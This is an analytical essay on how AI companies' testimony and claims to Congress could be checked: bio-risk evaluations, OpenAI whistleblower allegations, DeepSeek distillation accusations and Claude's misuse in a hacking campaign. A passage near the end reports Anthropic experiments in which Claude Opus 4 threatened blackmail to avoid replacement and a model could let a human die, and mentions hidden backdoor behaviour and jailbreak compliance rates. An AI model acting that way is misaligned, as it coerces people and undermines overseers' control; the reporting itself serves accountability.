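
Anthropic did not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing a summary. It could have given different readers different amounts.

| Layer | Reader | Contents | Errors the reader could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Number and type of questions, scoring scale, scores by model, rater agreement, any baseline, dated forecast | Claims that go beyond the scores |
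| Reviewers' report | Vetted biologists and statisticians, including known sceptics | Full questions, marking scheme, a sample of the model's answers | Poor questions or wrong marks |
| Classified annex | Officials with security clearance | The most dangerous answers, and how each might help an attacker | Dangers that are overstated or already widely known |
| Sealed copy | Nobody until an agreed date | The complete questions, results and forecast | Changes made after the testimony |

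The second layer would matter most. Reviewers would sign confidentiality agreements but would need the right to publish their overall verdict, even an unfavourable one. Under a similar standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, a company loses no credit for withholding a sensitive detail if it gives that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body. Readers would have little reason to trust the statement if the reviewers depended on the company for their next contract.

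The annex would have needed the government's cooperation, because a company can't classify its own documents. An agency would have had to accept them and decide how to handle them. That might have been difficult to arrange before the hearing, but the annex could have followed within a few months, and Anthropic was already briefing officials.

The sealed copy would protect against a company rewriting its forecast once it knows what happened. Anthropic could have given a copy to the committee or another custodian. It could also have kept the file itself and published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the contents. If the file was short or easy to guess, Anthropic would have needed to add random text to it so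 that nobody could test guesses against the hash. In 2026 a reviewer could have recalculated the hash from the file and compared it with the published one to confirm that the file was unchanged.

A published hash can show that a document existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. A company could also publish hashes of several forecasts and later reveal whichever one came true, so it would have to state publicly that there was only one. The sealed copy would not have helped senators on the day of the testimony, since they could not have read it, but it would have helped anyone trying to judge the forecast three years later.

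### Studies that published this much

OpenAI's trial shows that a company could publish most of this information without publishing a recipe. OpenAI withheld the tasks and the marking scheme, except for one example task and a few of its marking criteria. It published the number of participants and their qualifications, how it assigned them to groups, the scoring scales, the average scores and the name of its contractor. It also explained that the graders did not know which answers came from people with access to a model, and it printed the raw data in an appendix.

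Outsiders then used the data to argue that OpenAI had understated the danger. According to a forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus said that OpenAI's statistical methods underestimated the effect of having a model. Walsh explains that the main objection was to a correction that changed which results counted as statistically significant. Outsiders can't have the same argument about Anthropic's study because, unlike with OpenAI's, they don't know the scores.

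In the same month, Mouton and colleagues at RAND published their trial's design and average scores but not the teams' attack plans. So by early 2024 two organisations had shown that researchers could study this subject and publish enough for critics to assess their work, while withholding the dangerous parts. Both had an advantage over Anthropic because they had designed their studies for publication. Anthropic's red teaming was exploratory, and some of its records may have been too untidy to publish quickly.

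Ackerman and colleagues went further in December 2025, publishing the number of questions (1,010), the number of expert graders (15), the pass marks and many results. They withheld the model's name because it had refused so few questions that naming it might have led attackers to it. They also reported that they had discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median, and that this moved the medians by less than 2 per cent.

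Their paper also contains a discrepancy. At the lower pass mark, they report that 47.6 per cent of answers were either hazardous or both accurate and complete, but in their breakdown by category, this figure is at least 75 per cent in every category. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so either one set of figures is wrong or the definition changed between the two tables. Readers could not have caught this if they had published only their conclusion that the model posed a relatively low risk.

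By 2025 the large companies were publishing more than Anthropic had in 2023, but they still left out some of the most useful items. Reed and colleagues compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with criteria drawn up by McCaslin and colleagues. Of the 23 criteria they assessed, eight were fully met by at least one report, and 16 were at least partly met. None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or a description of what results would have shown its conclusion to be wrong.

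## Former OpenAI staff testify about internal security in 2024

Unlike Amodei, who ran Anthropic and could have released more of its evidence, a former employee may know as much about a company's practices but have no right to show anyone the proof. On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had worked in the industry. William Saunders, a researcher at OpenAI for three years, had resigned in February 2024. Helen Toner had sat on the OpenAI board from 2021 until November 2023, when she and three other directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. He soon returned, and she left. The other two witnesses, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, had worked at Google and Meta and spoke mostly about data, deepfakes and elections.

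### The claim about stealing models

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) wrote that OpenAI had not prioritized its internal security. For "long periods of time", weaknesses would have allowed him or "hundreds of other engineers" to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not allege that anyone had done so. In his spoken testimony, he referred to "employees", a larger group, instead of "engineers", according to the *Transcript* that Hendrix (2024) published on the website Tech Policy Press.

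Unlike Amodei's forecast, this was a claim about the past, so OpenAI could have checked it against its own records that day. Outsiders could not, because Saunders gave no dates and did not describe the weaknesses or say whether the company had fixed them. He had worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, rather than on security. He may well have known what his own user account could reach, but the figure of "hundreds" must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from knowing that colleagues had similar accounts. A thief would also have had to copy a very large file out of the company unnoticed, and Saunders did not describe OpenAI's monitoring.

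He attached one document, an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which he and other current and former staff of AI companies had signed that June. It contains arguments for protecting people who speak out but no internal records.

None of the seven senators who asked questions asked Saunders when the weaknesses had existed or how he knew about them. Blumenthal came closest when he read out a resignation message from Jan Leike, Saunders's former manager, that listed security among several neglected subjects. Saunders replied that OpenAI would need to "nail security" before it built more dangerous models. He later said that the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed its researchers down. The Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists the witnesses' testimony but no written questions.

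Some relevant evidence was already public in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report about a break-in in early 2023. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a staff forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board afterwards that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, and its head of security said it had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT.

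The report makes Saunders's general complaint more believable and shows that OpenAI could keep a serious incident quiet for more than a year. But it describes an outsider reading messages, which is different from hundreds of insiders being able to take a model.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published the day before the hearing, announced that the company was expanding "internal information segmentation", which limits what each employee can access, and hiring more security staff. These measures don't show whether OpenAI had the problem Saunders described, because a careful company without it would take them too. OpenAI did not address his allegation in the update, and nothing published since has confirmed or refuted it.

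OpenAI could have made the claim checkable by disclosing how many accounts could reach the models' files each month, when staff first reported a weakness, and when the company fixed it. Describing a weakness that no longer exists helps a thief very little. If even that seemed too risky, OpenAI could have used independent auditors, which Toner (2024) had recommended in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* as "a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency".

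### Launch dates and safety tests

Saunders told Blumenthal that OpenAI often promised customers a product by a certain date and decided afterwards how much safety work to do. Toner made the same point about "some companies" and wrote that serving on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, acknowledging limits on what she could discuss.

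She gave two examples, both of which the press had already reported. Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to coordinate on safety. In May 2024 OpenAI had launched GPT-4o a day before a Google event, and people inside OpenAI had since said that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time.

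Toner was a director at the time of the Indian launch, for which there is strong evidence. In a letter to Altman that August, Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a House member who are both Democrats, noted that Microsoft had first denied the episode and then reversed itself. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the launch was one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman.

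Toner had left OpenAI six months before the GPT-4o launch and Saunders three months before, so their account of it depended on what other employees had told reporters. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, summarised one such report in a letter to Altman, writing that staff had told The Washington Post that OpenAI "squeezed" its safety testing to meet a launch date it had set itself. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In its September statement, it also cited the system cards for GPT-4o and o1-preview as comprehensive accounts of its safety work. A system card can show which tests a company ran, but a reader can't easily tell from it whether the testers had enough time.

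Saunders's testimony about o1, which OpenAI had announced days earlier, was better supported. He said it was the company's first model to show steps towards biological risk, since it could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat. He had no inside knowledge of o1, but that finding came from tests OpenAI had published. He also credited the company with pioneering parts of this testing. At the end of the hearing he gave his own forecast of "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, which was more precise than anything Amodei had told the Senate. He added that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. Blumenthal did not ask whether the company had written its estimates down.

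Hawley read Toner a passage from Altman's 2023 testimony to the same subcommittee and asked whether it was accurate. In it, Altman had said that OpenAI tests extensively, brings in outside experts and improves a model's behaviour before any release. Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but that what mattered was how much testing was enough and who decided. Her answer shows that a true assurance may still tell a committee little. Her concession is more credible because she had voted to remove Altman and could have been expected to say something harsher.

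Hawley had also asked about Toner's earlier public statement that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's formal safety processes. She answered as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and referred again to the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports related testimony from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board's review. This supports Toner's account without proving it, since Murati was describing a statement to her rather than to the directors, and she has since founded a rival company. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but Musk's case was about whether OpenAI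 had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Murati was right.

### The exit agreements

The agreements OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign help explain Toner's caution and Saunders's lack of documents. They contained non-disclosure terms, which forbid revealing confidential information, and non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism, even criticism that uses only public facts.

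In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers banned departing staff for life from criticising the company, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the report. Saunders told the subcommittee that anyone who refused to sign stood to lose all their equity in the company.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back equity that staff had already earned. He said the clause should not have been there, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo reported days later that leaked company documents carried his signature and those of other executives. This suggested that he had known, though he may have signed without reading every clause. In an April 2025 court filing, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, declared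 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Markov could have faced legal consequences for deliberately lying in a court declaration.

OpenAI soon backed down. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that the company was freeing most former employees from the ban on criticism. Quartz quoted an exception for cases where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. By 31 July, OpenAI had told a group of senators that it had voided the terms for all current and former staff. It also said it had opened an anonymous hotline in March and that its handbook allowed reports to any government agency.

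Legislators of both parties asked OpenAI for records. Grassley requested the revised agreements and records of every request since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. Warren and Trahan requested the handbooks, the messages to staff and a list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols. In July, five senators had included questions about cybersecurity in a U.S. Senate letter (2024). The requests for records were better than any request senators had made of Anthropic in 2023, because the records could prove OpenAI wrong.

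The retreat left Saunders freer to criticise OpenAI, but it did not give him the right to hand over its files. A chief executive who leaves the numbers out of his testimony has chosen to, whereas a former employee may leave them out because his evidence is weak or because a contract forbids him to share strong evidence. A senator cannot tell which from the testimony alone, so the sensible response is to ask the company for the records that would test the claim.

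Committees sometimes issue a "friendly" subpoena to a person who wants to talk but fears a lawsuit, because a private contract generally does not excuse anyone from answering a subpoena.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Toner told Blumenthal that existing whistleblower laws work poorly for AI because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worries AI staff isn't illegal. An employee would have to guess whether a safety problem was enough of a financial issue for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, to offer protection. In July 2024, OpenAI staff had complained to the SEC that their agreements required the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.

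On 15 May 2025 Grassley introduced a bill to close this gap, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), with Hawley and Klobuchar among the cosponsors. According to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would forbid employers to retaliate against employees and independent contractors who report certain problems to their managers, a regulator, the Justice Department or Congress. These problems include security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, which is almost exactly what Saunders alleged. They also include failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even when those failures break no law. Workers could not waive these protections by agreement.

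The bill would make it safer to speak to Congress, but it would not require companies to release anything, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill already meets most of what strong legislation needs. They warned that it could still leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws, some of which now have their own whistleblower rules.

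The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support from both parties but has made little progress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsors the House version, and more than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass the bill in June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The Senate sent its version to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it by mid-2026, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected AI bills (2026), updated on 3 August, lists only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. The whistleblower bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

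### Witnesses who brought documents

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, testified in October 2021 to a different Senate subcommittee, which Blumenthal also chaired. Before leaving the company, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to Congress, the SEC and The Wall Street Journal, which published a series of articles before she testified.

Facebook objected that Haugen had not worked on some of the subjects she discussed, and she acknowledged this at the hearing. The same objection would apply to Saunders and security, but it did much less damage to Haugen because senators could read what the company's own researchers had written. The documents also let Facebook answer in detail. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already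 had such issues, and it published the slides with its own notes. Readers could see that the slide's headline was too broad and that the finding was still troubling. Nobody could correct or confirm Saunders's claims in this way.

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified in September 2025 to the subcommittee that had heard Saunders. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had interfered with research on the dangers children face in virtual reality. Current and former employees had already given Congress internal documents, which The Washington Post described the day before the hearing. Meta called the account a false narrative based on a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality business since 2022.

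Documents were less decisive here than in Haugen's case, because the allegation was partly about research Meta had prevented or deleted. A lawyer's memo can show that someone told researchers not to collect certain data, but not what a study would have found. Meta's count of approved studies does not settle the matter, since a company can approve many studies and still block the ones most likely to embarrass it. To test either side's account, a committee would need the proposals Meta rejected and the drafts as they stood before its lawyers' edits, and only Meta is likely to have a complete set.

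## OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims about DeepSeek, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given Congress unpublished findings about a competitor. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American models. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek had copied from their models and that DeepSeek's models would help with dangerous requests. The evidence of copying came mainly from logs of who had used the American models, which only the two companies held. The claim about dangerous requests was based on tests that any laboratory with the questions could have repeated on R1.

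The copying claim is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model thousands of questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The developer can also have the strong model mark the weaker model's answers, and train the weaker model to earn better marks. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model against the owner's terms of service.

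### What OpenAI told the House

By the end of January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had publicly referred to OpenAI's evidence against DeepSeek without giving details, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later set out its account in a letter to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. An executive, whom the committee did not name, wrote that OpenAI had investigated and found DeepSeek staff getting round its models' protections to obtain their "reasoning outputs", according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. Reasoning outputs are the steps a model writes out on its way to an answer. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek had used its models to grade answers and filter training data, according to Gizmodo.

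In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), published on 16 April, the committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create its model. The executive summary does not mention logs. CyberScoop traces the conclusion to OpenAI's letter and to meetings with American industry leaders, who said that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts.

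Some members soon dropped the word "likely". The Republican majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), presented the unlawful training as a fact, while the committee Democrats' release (2025) on the same day kept the qualification. At a hearing on 25 June, the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, described DeepSeek as a company "which used distilled U.S. models to advance its own platform", but cited no new evidence.

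The word "unlawful" was also doubtful. Breaking a company's terms of service is a breach of contract but not always a crime. In a second report, in April 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledged that existing law does not clearly cover some of the conduct the committee called stealing. It asked Congress to close one of these gaps by treating unauthorised distillation as a controlled transfer of technology.

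### What usage logs can prove

A company's logs record the account, time and network address behind each prompt, along with how the user paid and what the model replied. They can be good evidence that a particular firm's staff were using a model without permission. Resellers and proxy services make this harder to establish because they mix the traffic of many customers, but a careful investigator can often still do so.

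The purpose of the use is harder to prove. AI companies test their competitors' models all the time, and Anthropic ran a long series of tests on R1. A few dozen accounts would be enough for such testing. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts would point much more strongly to the collection of training data, but neither the committee's summary nor CyberScoop's account gives the number or pattern of prompts for OpenAI's 2025 claim.

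Even a complete log ends when the answer leaves the American company's servers, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek trained on the answer, which model it trained, or how much that model improved. An investigator would need DeepSeek's training files or a comparison of the two models. OpenAI offered some evidence of the second kind, telling the committee that R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with OpenAI's own models. Outsiders could examine R1, but they could not fully compare it with OpenAI's models because OpenAI showed users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Similar phrases could also have reached R1 indirectly, through ChatGPT answers that people had posted online.

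DeepSeek's own account does not settle the matter either. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from a university centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, quotes the company's explanation that it trained R1's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books", without synthetic data. OpenAI's accusation was about reasoning outputs, which a developer would normally add at a later stage. The Stanford graders gave DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

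Some of the evidence comes from public papers rather than company logs. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 to see how Chinese groups approach distillation. These papers make the accusation against DeepSeek more plausible, but they cannot show how it built R1. At a House Science subcommittee hearing in April 2025, witnesses warned members against dismissing China's progress as just imitation, according to Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek could have copied some American outputs and also made its own advances.

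### Anthropic's biology test

According to CryptoRank, Amodei said publicly in early 2025 that DeepSeek's model had done worst on an Anthropic test of whether models give out information useful for biological weapons. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, did not repeat that ranking when he testified to the Select Committee on 25 June. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he told members that DeepSeek's systems "exhibit the same risks" as American ones but lack the protections. He gave no figures in his spoken testimony, and nobody asked him for any.

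Clark (2025) reported in an addendum to his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, that Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization to R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. The model refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. If the models were equally likely to refuse, a gap as large as 4 against 12 would appear by chance about three times in 100, so the difference is probably real even with so few questions.

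But the same figures show that Claude answered about half of them. Clark compared R1-0528 with an "expected 50% refusal threshold", which one Claude model only just reached. He did not explain who had chosen the threshold or why a safe model should answer the other half of the questions. Some of the questions may have had legitimate scientific uses, but a reader would need to see examples, or at least the graders' reasons, to know.

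A model's willingness to answer is dangerous only if its answers are good. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1-0528 scored about 22 out of 100, up from 17 for the original R1, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. However, Clark volunteered that the R1 models beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one test of biological weaponization. He did not give those scores, which matter because a model that does well on the hardest questions and seldom refuses is the most worrying kind.

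Anthropic judged both R1 models to be about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the committee had quoted an unnamed American AI executive who put the gap at about three months. Clark's estimate is more useful because he named the tests and gave many of the scores, including some from hacking exercises and a programming task.

This was far more than Amodei had given the Senate in 2023, and readers could use it to catch exaggerations, including Clark's. He told the hearing that DeepSeek tests its models for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that", but R1-0528 had refused four questions. In his written statement, he had said only that doctrine was the "main area" where Anthropic saw signs of intervention.

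Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, also exaggerated despite the figures, writing in a question for the record that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), which Anthropic submitted eleven weeks after the hearing, Clark repeated the figures without correcting her. But he added a conclusion members had not heard in June, that R1 models did not have capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". That is much less alarming than "the same risks".

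The best outside check came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This supports Anthropic's broader claim that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. It does not confirm the result of 4 refusals in 24, because Anthropic's test used its own private questions.

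Clark gave a good reason for keeping those questions private. A developer that knows them can train its model to do well on them, and he said that some public tests had made the new R1 look closer to the frontier than it was. But this doesn't prevent a company from giving the questions to CAISI, and Clark wanted CAISI to run such tests itself.

### Questions about blackmail

At the same hearing, members questioned Clark much more closely about the behaviour of Anthropic's own model. Anthropic had published experiments in which Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some scenarios it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark described the experiment in his opening remarks and stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial.

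Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about a related experiment that Anthropic had published the week before, in which a model could let a human die to avoid being replaced. Clark replied in general terms about studying edge cases. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes", and Clark replied, "Correct." Neal Dunn, a Republican, had noticed that Claude used the damaging information without trying to verify it, and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. He said he was not sure he felt a lot better after Clark told him that developers could build such hidden behaviour into a model, that it was very hard to find, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a model for it.

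Neither man asked how often the models had misbehaved in Anthropic's experiments, though Anthropic had published that too. Still, Krishnamoorthi could press for a plain answer because he already knew it. He also brought the only evidence about DeepSeek that the committee itself produced that day. His staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek for a blog post promoting eating disorders, and Claude refused while DeepSeek agreed. One prompt proves little about a model in general, but anyone in the room with a phone could have repeated the test.

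Nobody asked Clark about copying, and he did not mention distillation in his spoken or written testimony. Ashley Hinson, a Republican, raised the copying of American technology with another witness, who worked for an advocacy group. She asked Clark about conflicts of interest arising from his colleagues' links to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Nobody raised the conflict that Clark was asking Congress to tighten controls on chips needed by DeepSeek, which competes with Anthropic.

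### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the Select Committee a memo with new accusations. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, OpenAI wrote that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" getting round its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid their source, and that it knew DeepSeek staff had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Defense One (2026) quotes a more cautious passage, in which OpenAI called its evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". Moolenaar was less cautious, saying Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek" (Taipei Times, 2026).

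Anthropic publicly made its own accusation eleven days later. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it wrote that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. More than 13 million came from MiniMax and 3.4 million from Moonshot. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000, just under 1 per cent of the total, though Congress talked about it most.

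Anthropic said it had identified each company with "high confidence" from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It said DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Thousands of these responses would be much more useful to a company training a reasoning model than to an ordinary customer, so the evidence about purpose is stronger than in OpenAI's 2025 account. But it can't confirm that account, because Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's activity and R1 had been out for more than a year when Anthropic made its claims.

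Anthropic said it was publishing the post to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It published totals, a description of its methods and one approximate prompt, which helped readers understand the accusation but not check it. It also wrote that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic's logs could not establish this, and it reported no experiment that did. Improving a model takes far fewer examples than training one from scratch, so 150,000 exchanges might matter, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

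None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Fudan University later published a commentary arguing that the dispute showed American unease about China's progress, especially with open models. That argument concerns motive and does not settle whether the accounts were fraudulent.

By April the accusations were being used to support one another. In its second report, the Select Committee cited OpenAI's 2025 account, OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's post and a similar complaint from Google, and recommended that the Commerce Department consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on a trade blacklist. Mahmood (2026), a witness from the America First Policy Institute, testified to the committee on 16 April and cited the committee's own 2025 conclusion as evidence, along with the companies' posts. He added that independent reporting had corroborated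 the claims. Readers could easily have counted four or five sources, although the claims came from two or three companies, each describing its own logs.

The committee itself found Chinese services openly reselling access to American models, including one that advertised "model distillation training" as a use. It acknowledged in a note that it had not confirmed whether the American companies knew of each service or had traced abuse to it.

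On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, as PBS News (2026) reported. He wrote that the government had information about these campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, but he named no company. The information would independently corroborate OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims if it came from intelligence agencies, but it may have come from the two companies themselves. They discussed the memo in classified briefings for House committee staff that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Kratsios also wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported.

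The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require assessments of such attacks and a public list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. If officials examined the logs for these assessments, Congress would then have evidence from someone other than the companies.

### Commercial interest and private logs

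Only Clark's claims were testimony. OpenAI made its accusations in a letter and a memo, and Anthropic published its distillation claims on its own website. Members of Congress can test testimony more easily than a letter because they can question the witness. The form has less effect on legal risk, since OpenAI wrote its 2025 letter for a committee investigation, the kind of proceeding that the federal false statements law most clearly covers. Anthropic's blog post, however, was not a statement to Congress.

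OpenAI and Anthropic stood to gain if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors. Anthropic's argument was also hard to disprove. In 2025, Clark presented DeepSeek's delays and shortage of computing power as signs that chip controls were working. In 2026, Anthropic argued that rapid Chinese progress also strengthened the case for the controls, because it came partly from distillation, which itself needs advanced chips. Both statements could be true, but legislators should notice when good and bad results for DeepSeek lead to the same recommendation.

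Critics also pointed out that OpenAI and other American companies face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission. The lawsuits are relevant to how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not to whether DeepSeek used the accounts. Some of what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed also went against their interests. OpenAI had to admit that users had got past its protections, and Clark reported results that made DeepSeek look less dangerous.

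The companies had sound reasons not to publish raw logs. Logs contain ordinary customers' prompts, particularly where a proxy service has mixed their traffic with a rival's. They can also be used to identify individual researchers, some of whom Anthropic said it had traced. A detailed account of how a company detects distillation would help others evade detection.

None of this prevents an independent evaluator from examining the logs in private. Anthropic and OpenAI could have shown one a random sample of the accounts they blamed on each company and the evidence for each attribution. The evaluator could have reported how many attributions the evidence supported and how many accounts might have belonged to ordinary customers. Anthropic and OpenAI could also have safely published monthly totals for each Chinese company, which readers could have compared with its model release dates.

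Testing the claim about how much distillation helped requires an experiment. An evaluator could train two copies of the same open model, giving only one 150,000 exchanges like those Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and compare their scores. Anthropic could run this experiment on its own computers without revealing customer data.

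## Anthropic's testimony on a Chinese hacking campaign, December 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world. On 17 December Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, described the campaign under oath to two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee. As in the DeepSeek dispute, most of the evidence was in usage logs that only Anthropic held. But this time the company had published a report nearly five weeks before the hearing, which gave security researchers time to point out what was missing and members time to read their objections.

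### What the report gave and left out

Anthropic's threat intelligence team gave the full account in a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The team wrote that it had detected the campaign in mid-September, and it attributed the campaign to "a Chinese state-sponsored group", which it labelled GTG-1002. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

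| Subject | What Anthropic gave | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries | Their names and countries, and the exact number of break-ins |
| Automation | The 80 to 90 per cent estimate, with timings for two example operations | What it counted to reach the estimate |
| Attackers | A label and a nationality | Any reason for the attribution |
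| Tools | General types, mostly free and publicly available | The names of the tools |
| Technical traces | Nothing that others could search for | Network addresses, file fingerprints and similar indicators |
| Response | Ten days of banning accounts and notifying authorities and affected organisations | The number of accounts and the names of the authorities |

Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work would have been smaller if it had counted the labour the attackers put in beforehand to write the software that directed Claude. In the two examples, the operators spent minutes reviewing results while Claude worked for hours, so people accounted for between about 1 and 14 per cent of the time. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building that software was "the hardest part of this entire system", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered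 hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

Anthropic also wrote that it had validated "a handful of successful intrusions", but did not explain how. It could see only the attackers' use of Claude, and it reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A log entry of a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence that it happened. Confirmation from the victims would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic had contacted some of them, but it did not write that any had confirmed a break-in.

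In a shorter post published with the report, Anthropic wrote that it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. In the full report, it stated this as fact. Neither document gives a reason. Anthropic also wrote in the post that the attackers had made "thousands of requests per second" at their peak. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate hundreds of times lower. Readers could have caught the mistake by comparing the post with the full report, which gave the lower rate.

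### The dispute over missing indicators

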